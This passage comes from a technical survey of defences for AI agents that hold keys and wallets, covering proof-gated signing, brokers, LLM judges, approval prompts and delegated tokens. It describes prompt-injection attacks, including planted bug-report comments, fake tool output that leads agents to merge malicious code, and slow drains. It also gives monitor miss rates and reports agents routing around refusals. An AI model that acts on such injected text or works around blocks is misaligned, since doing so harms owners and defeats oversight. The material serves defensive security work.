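
The wallet measures its balances before and after the batch within a single transaction, so nobody can insert another transaction between the two measurements. It reverts the batch if any balance ends below its minimum, so the outcome of a batch that completes must be one that the solver covered. This proof doesn't depend on how the attacker caused the drift, so it also covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

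The theorem assumes that the wallet's code is correct, the token contracts report balances truthfully, and the real prices lie within the range. It also assumes that the guard is the only program that can use the signing key, because an agent with the key could call the wallet without any conditions.

### Results on 260 scripted scenarios

Ghosh tested the method on a local blockchain, with a wallet holding about $1.85 million in simulated assets. The 260 scenarios covered 14 kinds of attack and 12 kinds of legitimate activity, with ten variants of each. Scripts played both the misled agent and the attacker. A scenario counted as harmful if, without any defence, an attacker gained money, money was destroyed, or one of the wallet's vaults changed owner. This definition doesn't depend on the guard's policy, so the guard couldn't score well just by enforcing its own rules.

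| Defence | Harmful scenarios prevented, of 140 | Legitimate scenarios passed, of 120 | Value lost to attackers or destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 120 | $12.18 million |
| Static allowlist | 100 (71.4%) | 100 (83.3%) | $558,000 |
| Simulation and value policy | 81 (57.9%) | 117 (97.5%) | $855,000 |
| Proof-Gated Signing | 131 (93.6%) | 117 (97.5%) | $42,000 |

Ghosh designed both the defence and the scenarios, and warns that the rates don't predict how well the defence would work against real attackers. The rates depend heavily on the mix of attacks, so the results for each kind of attack are more useful than the totals. The allowlist beat simulation largely because most of the attacks used contracts that weren't on the list, and it would have done worse if more of them had used listed contracts.

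The attacker gained nothing in any of the 50 drift scenarios. The wallet reverted the transaction in 40 of them, including all ten attacks through an upgradeable pool. The allowlist also stopped those ten, but only because the pool wasn't on it.

Ten of the reverted transactions were payments in a token whose owner raised the transfer fee to between 30% and 90% after the check. The wallet's balance fell by exactly the expected amount, so a condition on that balance would have passed, but the payee received only 10–70% of the money. The wallet reverted these payments because it also had a condition on the amount the payee received. When Ghosh removed this condition for comparison, all ten attacks succeeded. An independent audit found that an early version of the guard had mistakenly credited the full intended payment.

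In the ten drift scenarios that didn't end in a revert, the attacker read the conditions in the pending transaction and looked for a profitable sandwich attack that would satisfy them. None existed, because the tolerance was only 1% and the attacker would have had to pay the pool's 0.3% fee twice. The same attacker took between $13,300 and $32,300 per scenario from an unprotected wallet. A wider tolerance or lower fees might leave some profit, so an owner who raises the tolerance to reduce failed trades also gives attackers more to take.

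An attack can do harm without earning the attacker anything. In *On Identifying Sound Conditions for Frontrunning Resistance*, Holler, Dübler and colleagues (2026) studied 393 flaws, found by auditors in smart contracts, that let someone profit or interfere by getting a transaction in first. The standard measure of attackers' profits didn't capture 55% of them. In one voting contract, for example, an attacker can block any new candidate by registering the same identifier first. An attacker who only wants to obstruct can also change a pool before each of an agent's attempts to trade, so that every attempt reverts and the agent still pays network fees. The delay could be expensive if the agent has to repay a loan by a deadline.

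The protection is fairly fast and cheap. The median check took 0.16 seconds, and the conditions added about 41,000 units of gas, Ethereum's measure of computing work. Ghosh puts that at about $1 under moderate network fees. The guard wrongly refused three legitimate trades, each worth $100,000 or more. Their actual costs of 2.2–2.6% were acceptable, but those costs would have exceeded the limit at the least favourable prices.

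### Slow drains

All nine failures came from one kind of attack, in which the agent makes 20 to 30 trades at a pool that pays slightly less than a fair price. Each trade loses about 1.8%, which is within the guard's 3% limit, but the losses also count towards the session budget, and the guard stops signing when the next trade would exceed it. The attacker gained between $4,530 and $4,760 in these nine cases, just under the $5,000 budget. Without the guard, the attacker gained between $5,700 and $10,800 from this kind of attack. In the tenth variant, the first trade would have lost too much, so the guard refused it.

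The budget applies to each session separately, so an attacker who keeps control for ten sessions could take almost $50,000. If the agent could start a new session itself, the attacker could reset the budget at will. An owner can prevent this by having the guard keep one total across sessions, as it would for a daily spending cap.

A much smaller budget would interfere with normal work, because ordinary fees and price movements also count as losses. Ghosh ran five sessions of 40 random legitimate transactions each, and the guard passed 183 of the 200. In three sessions the budget ran out after 23 to 31 transactions, which caused nine of the refusals. When pool prices could move away from the guard's fixed reference prices, only 155 passed.

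### A language model as reviewer

Some developers have proposed using a second language model to review an agent's transactions. *Proof-Gated Signing* tested this with Claude Opus 5.5 on 60 harmful and 60 legitimate scenarios. The model saw the user's task and the decoded calls, and in a second run it also saw the simulated effects. It stopped 58.3% of the attacks in each run, while the guard stopped 93.3%. Although the model's total was the same in both runs, its results varied widely by kind of attack.

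| Attack, five scenarios of each | Stopped by reviewer | Stopped by reviewer with simulation | Stopped by guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake pool that pays out 1% | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Sandwich attack | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Upgradeable pool | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Token fee raised before a sale | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Fake bridge to another blockchain | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Slow drain | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The simulation helped the reviewer with the fake pool, because it showed the money disappearing. With the upgradeable pool it made the reviewer worse, approving all five attacks with a simulation but only two without one. The simulation had run before the upgrade, so it showed a normal trade, and the reviewer took this as evidence of safety. The difference is only three decisions, and Ghosh tested only one model. But any reviewer, human or machine, could make the same mistake if nobody explains that the simulation may be out of date.

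A reviewer can catch risks the guard doesn't check for. Without the simulation, Claude flagged every sandwich scenario before the attack happened, because the agent had offered to accept any price. It also refused all five legitimate trades that had the same setting, which is a reasonable precaution. The guard let those trades through and relied on its own minimum. An owner could use both, with the model flagging risky requests and the wallet enforcing the result.

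Ghosh also ran 20 episodes in which Claude models operated the wallet themselves. Most of the planted instructions failed, but two models each proposed a deposit to the fake bridge, which looked just like a real one in the documentation they had read. The guard blocked both deposits.

### Wallets that enforce their previews

Some wallets already use a simpler version of this idea. According to *What are transaction simulations?*, MetaMask's smart accounts in the browser extension revert a transaction if its result doesn't match the preview. This protection is on by default when the user deals with an untrusted contract. Berger's *Phantom enhances anti-spoofing transaction security using Lighthouse Protocol* describes similar checks on Solana, another blockchain. Phantom warns that these checks can make an otherwise successful transaction fail.

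These conditions also protect against contracts that detect simulations. Hu and colleagues found that MetaMask and another wallet, Rabby, set the network fee to zero when simulating. A malicious contract could check the fee, show a payout if it was zero, and take the user's money otherwise. Both wallets responded by hiding the previews of such transactions. A condition enforced on the blockchain checks the real execution, so it blocks the theft even if the preview was wrong.

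But enforcing a preview only ensures that the transaction does what the preview showed. If a prompt-injected agent asks to send the whole balance to a thief, the preview is accurate and the transaction goes through. A person reading the preview might notice the recipient, but the agent may be running unattended. Ghosh's guard would reject the request because the thief isn't a permitted payee.

MetaMask also has a wallet for agents. According to MetaMask's *Architecture*, the wallet simulates each transaction and scans it for threats before it executes, and the owner must approve anything suspicious. Where possible, the wallet combines a token approval and the trade that needs it into one atomic batch. This prevents anyone from acting between the two steps, but doesn't guarantee a minimum result from the trade. MetaMask covers losses of up to $10,000 a month on eligible transactions that it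 had judged safe.

*EIP-7906* (Forshtat, Nacson and colleagues, 2025), a draft standard, would build outcome checks into Ethereum itself. The last steps of a transaction could inspect every balance and contract it had changed, and cancel the changes if they broke the owner's rules. *EIP-7906* warns against comparing the outcome with a price that the transaction can influence, because an attacker could move the price first to make a bad trade look fair. Ghosh's guard avoids this by fixing the minimum amounts before it signs.

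### What the conditions don't cover

The wallet can check only the transactions it carries out, so the conditions don't apply when a thief uses a signed permit or an old allowance. The owner still needs to check signed messages separately, for example by working out their authority closure.

The guarantee also excludes assets that the guard doesn't track, such as collectibles and investments whose value it can't read. The guard refuses transactions that move tokens it has no price for, which is safe but prevents an agent from using many smaller tokens. The wallet also has no condition for an allowance whose spender never appeared in the simulation.

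Transfers between blockchains are even harder to check. When the wallet sends money to a bridge, the matching payment arrives later on another blockchain, where the condition can't run. The guard can detect only the loss, so it refuses legitimate bridges along with fake ones. An owner who needs a bridge has to approve it explicitly, and the protection then depends on the owner approving only legitimate bridges.

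The policy can be wrong. If an owner is tricked into listing a thief's address as a supplier, the guard will treat a theft as a payment. If the reference price for a token is far too low, the guard may accept a trade that sells the token for much less than it is worth. The solver would correctly prove that both transactions follow the policy.

### Why most web APIs can't do this

A blockchain can revert a batch because all the contracts involved keep their records on the same system, which discards the changes if a condition fails. A web service usually makes a change permanent before it replies, so the broker sees the result only after the service has sent the email or placed the order. The broker can then send a new request for a refund or cancellation, but the service may refuse it.

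Some services accept conditional requests, which fail if a record has changed since the client last read it. This prevents an agent from overwriting a newer version of a document. However, the service checks the state before the action, not the result, and the check can't cover a task that involves several companies. If an agent books a flight with one company and a hotel with another, neither company can cancel the other's booking when its own fails.

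Even a service that promises atomic actions may not deliver them. *Safety Invariants for Agents Orchestrating Irreversible State Transitions* (Yin, 2026) describes an exchange whose API was supposed to cancel an order and replace it in one step. When the exchange rejected the replacement, it still cancelled the original, which left the user with no order. In another case, software wrongly reported that a swap of 200 USDT had failed, and a retry executed the swap a second time. Yin recommends reporting unclear outcomes as uncertain and retrying only after confirming that the first attempt had no effect.

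Agents that work with files and websites face drift too. A web page can change between a browser agent's plan and its click, and the survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that researchers found this problem in ten open-source browser agents. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) tested agents on 66 tasks where a file or an API's response could change between the check and its use. They rewrote prompts, monitored for changes, and combined separate tools so that less could happen between the two steps. Together, these measures reduced the share of vulnerable runs only from 12% to 8%.

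## Who may change the policy or grant an exception

A domain list or spending cap protects a key only while an attacker can't edit that list or cap. Someone who can add a domain to a key's list can have the broker send the key there, and someone who can raise a cap can spend up to the new limit. Because anyone who can change a policy can get whatever it withholds, owners have to guard the right to change it like any other secret. Binding a policy to its ciphertext, as described earlier, keeps an intruder from rewriting the stored rules, but it doesn't determine who may change them with the broker's own commands.

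### Separating the agent from the administrator

An agent needs permission to make requests, but not to change the rules for them, which is an administrator's job. If both use the same login, an agent compromised by prompt injection may be able to change the rules to allow requests that the policy denies.

AgentSecrets lets the agent check which keys are out of date, fetch new versions, make authenticated calls and read the log, but a person needs the administrator role and a password to change the list of allowed domains. AgentSecrets also supplies written instructions for the agent to confirm with the user before changing the list. These instructions are much weaker protection than the password requirement, because a prompt injection can override them but can't supply a password the agent doesn't have.

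A company can give the two roles to different people. In the example from HashiCorp's *Secure agent permissions with Vault*, an agent works for a developer named Danielle. It may read a repository token but no production secrets, and it may not write anything, although Danielle can do both. Oliver, who runs the company's Vault, sets these limits, called ceiling policies. HashiCorp describes the permitted actions as an intersection:

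permitted = *H* ∩ *A* ∩ *C* ∩ *R*

Here *H* is what the human may do, *A* what the agent may do, *C* the ceiling, and *R* the permissions written into the token for this request. An attacker who deceives both Danielle and the agent still can't get production secrets through the agent, because only Oliver can raise the ceiling. *R* lapses when the token expires, so permission for one task doesn't become permanent.

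Someone who runs an agent alone has both roles, so the software needs another way to tell them apart. Circle's wallet lets the agent read its spending limits freely but requires a code sent by email for every change to them. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026) proposes a wallet that keeps credentials out of the model's context, and also recommends confirming policy changes through a separate channel. Approval doesn't protect the policy if the agent can reach the approval channel, so Circle tells owners to enter the code themselves and never to give an agent unrestricted access to their email.

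An authorised change can also leave a temporary gap in protection. To edit an existing list of permitted contracts on a blockchain, a Circle customer first resets the rules for that blockchain and then enters the ones to keep. The old list doesn't apply in between, so it makes sense to stop the agent before the reset.

Settings that come with the files an agent works on are another risk. Anthropic received three reports of flaws that let code run in Claude Code before the user had consented. In the simplest case, a downloaded project contained a settings file with a command that would run automatically, and Claude Code read the file before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Claude Code now waits for the user's answer before reading the file. A broker should likewise never accept rules from any location that outsiders can write to.

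### What a refusal reveals

If an owner forgets to list a host that an agent legitimately needs, the agent's request fails and somebody has to find out why. As noted under host binding, OpenClaw's refusal includes the command that would allow the host, which helps both honest users and attackers. The command changes the standing rule, so a user who runs it to make a one-time exception allows the host permanently.

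The vault svault-ai, or Svault, by contrast, hides the reason for a denial from the agent. According to Svault's *Policy engine*, the agent sees only "denied: request not authorized for this secret", whatever the cause, while the owner can find the real reason in the audit log. Svault's *Security model* explains that an agent could otherwise keep adjusting a rejected request until it passed.

Subramanian and Sengupta also want all denials to be identical, so that the wallet doesn't become an oracle, a system whose answers reveal hidden information piece by piece. Suppose a request has to meet three hidden conditions, each with ten possible values. If every refusal names the condition that failed, an attacker can solve them one at a time in at most 30 tries. With identical refusals, it could take 1,000. Svault also limits guessing by sealing a medium- or high-sensitivity secret after five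 denials in five minutes. No agent can then get the secret until a person enters the master credential again. An injected agent can misuse this to cut off every other agent that needs the secret, but an outage usually does less harm than a leak.

With generic refusals, a legitimate agent can't correct an honest mistake, and its user has to search the log. Whether they are worth this trouble depends on the rule. Hiding a host binding gains little, provided the agent can't change it, because an attacker who knows that a key may go only to `api.openai.com` still doesn't control that host. Hiding is more useful for a rule that depends on the agent's stated reason, because an attacker who knows what counts as a good reason can write one.

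In Claude Code's auto mode, a model reviews the agent's actions. When it denies one, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer path without working around the block, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. After three consecutive denials, or 20 in a session, a person has to decide. The limit is necessary because agents tend to try another route after a refusal. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permissions, one interviewee had refused several requests, and the agent carried on another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the intended boundary.

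### Approval fatigue

A system can ask a person about requests that no rule covers, but people soon stop reading the prompts. Anthropic's telemetry showed that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) put the figure at 97%. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless.

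An experiment in the same article is better evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work, and one permission prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. They caught the command about 17% of the time when it appeared early in a session, and about 5% of the time when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the result to support a change to its product, but the decline within sessions is hard to explain except by fatigue.

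Many users avoid the prompts altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically.

Asking people to write rules in advance doesn't necessarily help. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. Its blocking rate for the seven actions was 20 percentage points lower than that of people who reviewed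 every action. The group had chosen "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, which only postponed those decisions to a moment when the user may be busy. Participants approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through.

A broker also should not relax its policy just because the user keeps approving similar requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline instead of trust. A broker that learned from them could grant standing permission only because the user was tired or rushed.

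### Which requests deserve approval

Owners have limited attention, so they should save it for the few requests where a mistake would be serious and a fixed rule isn't enough. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveyed 15 production systems with approval prompts and found that most request approval for single commands or calls. The wallet company Cobo offers more selective rules, which can allow a request, deny it or hold it for approval depending on details such as the destination, the contract and the value. For example, an owner could let small payments to known suppliers through and hold any payment to a new address.

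Requests whose effects can't be undone deserve more scrutiny. Releasing the plain value of a bearer credential is one of these, because the owner can't take back a copy. Fixed boundaries can settle many other requests without asking a person. When Anthropic put Claude Code in a sandbox that let it work freely within a project but blocked network access by default, permission prompts fell by 84%.

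People also seem to review larger decisions more carefully. Claude Code users reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of its permission requests. This suggests that one review of a whole task can get more attention than 50 reviews of its steps, though plans may also give users more to disagree with.

### What the prompt must show

An approval prompt can be useless even to an attentive reader. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* attributes 31 of its incident reports partly to uninformative prompts, which showed a command but not its effects. For instance, a user who approves a command that runs a setup script also approves whatever the script contains.

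A user may approve a harmful request because the harm depends on an earlier step. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into `report.csv`, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name looks ordinary, so a prompt that shows only this step gives the user no reason to refuse.

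The researchers tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 for each. Every volunteer judged six harmful and six legitimate requests.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
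| The same facts, with relevant steps linked in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing more information. The last two prompts contained the same facts, and the adjusted difference between them was uncertain, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Even with the best prompt, volunteers approved about a quarter of the harmful requests, so an owner shouldn't rely on approval alone to protect a valuable key.

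An approval prompt for the use of a secret should name the secret, the real destination and the exact action or amount, and show the user's original instruction. It should also show where any outgoing data came from and whether the action can be undone. The broker has to take these facts from its own records, because an attacker may have written the agent's description. The approval should cover only that exact request, as in Yu and colleagues' protocol, where changing the operation invalidates the user's signature.

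### A language model as gatekeeper

A model can review requests faster than a person and doesn't tire. Svault uses one, called a judge. Before consulting it, Svault applies fixed rules about the caller, the purpose category, the time and the frequency of requests. According to the Svault source code, the judge then receives the secret's name and sensitivity tier, but never the secret itself, along with the caller's name, recent activity, the agent's stated reason, and any notes from the owner about what the secret is for.

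The judge replies with "allow" or "deny" and a score from 0 to 100 for its confidence that the request is legitimate. Svault releases the secret only if the answer is "allow" and the score reaches a threshold, which the owner can set separately for the medium and high tiers. Svault's tests use thresholds of 60 and 80. If the judge can't be reached or gives an unusable answer, the outcome depends on the tier.

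| Tier | Judge working | Judge unavailable | Judge switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Released, normally without asking the judge | Released | Released |
| Medium | Released if the score reaches the medium threshold | Released and flagged in the log | Released and flagged in the log |
| High | Released if the score reaches the high threshold | Refused | Available only to a person |

Refusing every medium-tier request during an outage would stop ordinary work, even though those requests have already passed the fixed rules. For a high-tier secret, a wrong release could do more harm than the delay. An owner should therefore put a secret in the medium tier only if the fixed rules alone would protect it acceptably.

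Switching the judge on also loosens the policy for high-tier secrets, which no agent can get otherwise. An agent can then get them by giving a convincing enough reason, so the model has replaced a person in deciding whether to release them.

The case for such a judge is that the people who write the rules can't foresee every need. An agent repairing a failed database update may need a password that nobody expected it to use, and a model can recognise that the request makes sense. It can also detect when an agent asks to use a payment key for a task unrelated to payments.

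The main objection is that the judge, like the agent, reads text an attacker can shape. In Svault, the agent writes the reason for its request, so an injected agent can supply a false reason that fits the secret. The source code describes the judge as a "soft control" that a crafted reason could persuade. A wrong approval is serious because Svault gives the agent the secret in plain text, and the judge cannot control what happens to it afterward. Svault discloses these limits and describes itself as a tool for cooperative and semi-trusted agents.

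Anthropic's classifier for auto mode has better evidence of what the user wants. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the material the agent has read. The agent therefore can't argue for its actions, and most injected text never reaches the classifier. A judge for secrets could work the same way, by comparing the user's actual request with the exact use the agent proposes.

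In Anthropic's early tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data and 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. In most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. In the later experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that people were shown.

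A separate test of prompt injection provides less evidence about the classifier. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded with the permission checks off, so there were almost no successful attacks for the classifier to block. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

Together, the results support using a model to narrow what fixed rules already allow, as in the blockchain transaction reviews discussed earlier, but not letting it override a domain rule or a spending cap.

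### Revoking access and replacing keys

An owner who discovers misuse can revoke the agent's permission to use the key, or rotate the key by replacing it with a new one. Revocation is enough if the agent could only use the key through a broker. If the agent or an attacker may have seen the key's plain value, the owner also has to cancel the old key at the service that issued it, because a copy works without the broker.

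Revocation can take a while to reach every part of a system. Infisical's proxy rechecks each agent's permissions every 60 seconds by default, and stops using the agent's keys if permission has been withdrawn. Some services check a signed token without contacting another service, which is fast but makes revocation very hard or impossible before the token expires. Subramanian and Sengupta suggest either tokens that last about five minutes or an online check at each use, which they think is usually worth the small delay.

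Rotation is more disruptive because every program that shares the key stops working until it gets the new one, so an owner may put it off. Giving each agent its own credential makes the decision easier. In Claude Cowork, for example, each session has its own limited token, which Anthropic can revoke without cancelling the user's token.

Neither step reverses what has already happened, including finalised payments. When an OpenClaw run closes, its proxy cuts the run's connections, but it can't recall data it has already sent. The attacker may also have used the key to create something that outlasts it, such as a second API key, a login key like the one left on METR's server, or a token allowance on a blockchain. The owner must find and cancel each of these separately, which requires a record of what the agent did.

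### What the log must record

Anthropic has noted that the log of a successful prompt injection may contain only an authorised API call. An investigator needs to connect that call to the instruction that caused it to reconstruct the misuse.

| What each record should contain | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Time, session and request number | The order of events |
| The agent's verified identity and the user it acted for | Whose access to revoke |
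| The secret's name and version, but not its value | Which key to replace |
| Destination, action, amount and recipient | What the agent tried to do |
| Policy version, decision, reason and any approver | Whether a rule, a model or a person let it through |
| The service's reply, including identifiers of anything created | What took effect and what still needs cancelling |
| References to the user's request and the material the agent had read | Where the injected text came from |

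Existing logs cover parts of this. The sample log from AgentSecrets shows the time, method, address, key name and result of each call. A line for a Stripe charge shows that the charge succeeded but not its amount, so an investigator would have to get that from Stripe. The log format has no field for the secret's value, so keys can't be stolen from the log. Svault records the reason for each decision, the name the agent gave for itself, and the operating-system account that made the request, which the agent can't fake.

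The log should also include refused requests, because a series of refusals may be the first sign of an attack. It should record each policy change too, with the old and new rules and the name of whoever made the change. Otherwise, an investigator may see a payment that complied with the policy and not realise that somebody had raised the cap an hour earlier.

Logging the full text of every request would make investigations easier, but it would also collect customers' documents and messages in one place. A broker can store a hash instead. An investigator who has an identical copy of a file can then check whether it was sent, but can't recover the contents of an unknown file from its hash. The log should be on a machine the agent can't write to, since an attacker who could change the policy would have good reason to delete the record of the change.

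## Misuse that stays within the policy

An agent can do harm even when the broker enforces every rule correctly. An attacker who controls what the agent reads can steer it towards requests that the rules permit, and the broker will supply the key. This in-policy misuse is why people disagree about how much a broker achieves.

DataRobot's *Credentials should never reach the model* argues for keeping keys outside the agent. If a broker holds the token, the worst outcome is a call that the token's rules already limit. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, published by the security company Sophos, McKerchar points out that a compromised agent doesn't need a secret to abuse an API. On that view, attackers facing a broker would steer the agent's actions instead of stealing its keys.

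Both points are right, and two thefts described earlier show when each matters. A broker that held METR's key and capped spending would have prevented most of the loss. Hiding the signing key from the crypto agent AIXBT wouldn't have helped, because the thief only had to give the agent instructions. An attacker who steals a key can do everything the service allows, while one who steers an agent can do everything the policy allows for as long as the steering works. If the policy permits nearly everything the key can do, the owner gains little from the broker except faster revocation and a better log.

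Kenney and colleagues rate the threat from over-privileged connectors at 20 out of 25 without their company's vault and 15 with it, though these ratings are expert judgments, not measurements. *Kairos* (2026) describes a similar limitation of sandboxes, which restrict where an agent's actions can reach but not how it uses the access it has.

### A repository token and a planted instruction

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug that someone has reported in a public GitHub repository. The broker holds the GitHub token and enforces five rules:

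- **Host:** the token may go only to `api.github.com`.
- **Method:** the agent may not send DELETE requests.
- **Path:** requests may concern only this repository's files, branches, issues and pull requests (proposed code changes).
- **Quota:** the agent may make at most 30 changes a day.
- **Approval:** a person must approve every merge into the main branch.

An attacker has added a comment to the bug report with instructions for the agent. The table assumes that the agent obeys them.

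| What the planted text asks for | Rule that stops it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Send the token to another server | Host | Nothing, if the broker checks the host correctly |
| Delete other people's comments | Method | The agent can overwrite their text with a PATCH request |
| Read another private repository | Path | The agent may have a second credential that reaches it |
| Flood the repository with comments | Quota | The first 30 comments appear |
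| Merge an unwanted change | Approval | The reviewer may approve it by mistake |
| Close a genuine security report | None | Other developers may never see the report |
| Post private information in a comment | None | Anyone can read and copy it |
| Hide a flaw in the requested fix | None before the merge | The reviewer may miss the flaw |

The last three actions use the same host, methods and paths as the developer's own task. Rules that allow a comment asking for more details about the bug therefore also allow one that leaks a customer's address. The owner could forbid comments, but then the agent couldn't ask for those details. Requiring approval for every comment would stop more attacks but would cause the approval fatigue described earlier.

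Approval can also fail because the agent has been misled. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested three widely used coding agents with text that imitated the output of the agents' own tools. The agents concluded that they had already reviewed a malicious change, so they proposed merging it. All three asked the user first, but the reasoning they displayed relied on the fake review, so the merge looked safe. A reviewer who opened the change on GitHub could have spotted the problem, but doing so would use up some of the time the agent was meant to save.

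Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, measured how often rules of this kind fail to block an ordinary-looking action. They had agents repair five small Python projects and planted instructions in documentation, source comments, test output and other places. The instructions asked the agent to run a project utility or write to a project file, which might be reasonable in another task but wasn't needed for the repair. With no restrictions, the agents carried out the attack in 47 of 75 runs. A fixed list of forbidden files and commands lowered the count to 46, and a policy written for the specific task, before the agent read any of the planted text, lowered it only to 33.

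The task-specific policy failed so often because the repair required write access to the source code. The experiment controlled access to files and commands rather than a GitHub token, but a policy for a token has the same problem. The experiment tested one model, Qwen3.5-Flash, against deliberately strong attacks, so the rates would probably be much lower for the models that resist injection best.

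### One service supplies the data and another carries it out

Now suppose the agent can also read a customer database through the broker. The database key may go only to the database's host, and only for reading. The planted comment claims that the bug affects one customer and asks for that customer's record. The attack then takes two requests:

1. The agent reads the record from the database. The request obeys the database key's policy.
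2. The agent posts the record in a public comment. The request obeys the GitHub token's policy.

The broker approves the first request if *P*₁(*r*₁) is true and the second if *P*₂(*r*₂) is true, where *P*₁ and *P*₂ are the policies attached to the two secrets. The leak depends on whether *r*₂ contains information from the reply to *r*₁, which neither policy tests. That information passed through the agent's context, where the broker has no rules. *APPA* (2026) makes the general point that checks on single tools, even together, don't guarantee where information ends up.

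Writing a rule for each combination quickly becomes impractical. If an agent uses *n* services that can each supply or receive data, there are *n*(*n* − 1) routes from one to another, or 90 for ten services.

McKerchar describes a simpler precaution, based on what the programmer Simon Willison calls the lethal trifecta. An agent is most exposed to data theft when it can read private data, processes untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. Removing any one of these stops the attack. The developer could give one session the database key but no way to post anything, and another the GitHub token but no access to customer data. But a person then has to carry information between the sessions when a task needs both, as many of the most useful tasks do.

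### A second credential for the same resource

A rule attached to a secret applies only to requests that use that secret. The broker's path rule may limit its GitHub token to one repository, but the developer may also have logged in to GitHub's command-line program on the same computer. If an injected agent finds that login, it can reach every repository the developer can. The agent could also use a token that the attacker put in the planted text, as in the Claude Cowork attack.

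DataRobot's remedy is to block every route by which the agent could use a credential without going through the broker. To do this, the owner has to control the network as well as the secrets, and find any stray logins.

A more robust approach puts the rule on the resource. Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, proposes this for Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. A policy in the Kubernetes server forbids agent accounts from deleting a service or reducing it to zero copies. The server checks every request, so the policy still applies if an agent bypasses the broker with a stolen agent token. It would not apply to a token from a human's account, because it covers only agents' identities. GitHub's branch protection works similarly, but covers everyone except the accounts that the owner exempts. Podala Narasimha reports no measurements of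 how well the design works, and lists harmful actions that comply with the policy among the remaining risks.

### Narrow scopes and short-lived tokens

A service such as GitHub can limit a token to one repository and to certain actions there, such as changing code but not issues. GitHub checks these limits on every request, including GraphQL requests that a broker's path rules may misclassify. In the repository example, an agent whose token lacked write access to issues couldn't close the security report or comment on the bug. It could still put a hidden flaw in the fix, because making the fix requires permission to change code.

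*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) recommends deriving a coding agent's permissions from the developer's task, so an agent fixing a failing test gets no write access to the build pipeline. Kenney and colleagues recommend separate identities for reading and writing, and a token for each user instead of a shared administrator token.

A short lifetime limits how long a thief can use a copied token, but an attacker who is steering the agent can have it request new tokens for as long as the session lasts. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* therefore proposes that a separate service issue a new credential for each operation. If the service checks each operation before issuing the credential, it does limit a steered agent, but it then needs the same rules as a broker.

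The evidence for these measures comes mostly from reasoning and long experience with ordinary software, not from tests on agents under prompt injection. The measures take little effort when a service supports them, but if the owner underestimates what the task needs, the agent will stop halfway.

### Tokens that can only lose rights

A parent agent often hands part of its work to helper agents. If it gives them a copy of its own token, an attacker whose injection reaches any helper gains the parent's full authority. A macaroon, a type of token that Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014, lets the parent remove rights before passing the token on.

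The issuing service starts with a secret key *k* and an identifier, and computes a signature with HMAC, the keyed hash function described earlier. Anyone holding the token can add a condition *c*ᵢ, called a caveat, by hashing it with the current signature:

σ₀ = HMAC(*k*, id)

σᵢ = HMAC(σᵢ₋₁, *c*ᵢ)

The token the parent passes on contains the identifier, the list of caveats and only the latest signature. The service has *k*, so it can recompute the whole chain and check that the request meets every caveat. A helper can add another caveat, but it can't remove the last one without the previous signature, which it can't calculate from the one it has.

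Suppose a parent agent has a token that lets it read and write one repository. It adds the caveats "read only" and "expires in ten minutes" to a copy of the token, then gives the copy to a helper that runs the tests. If an attacker takes over the helper by planting text in the test output, they can't use the helper's token to change code. But if the helper's report carries the planted text back to the parent, the attacker could take over the parent too and change code with its original token.

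Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, built a broker on this principle. When one agent delegates to another, the broker issues a new token that has no more rights than the old one, expires soon and works only with the recipient's verified identity. The broker checks every call, and each check took about 2.6 microseconds. It rejected all 200,000 forged tokens. In 2,000 random scenarios, a compromised helper could reach an average of 1.5 actions, compared with all 8,100 when agents shared an ordinary bearer token.

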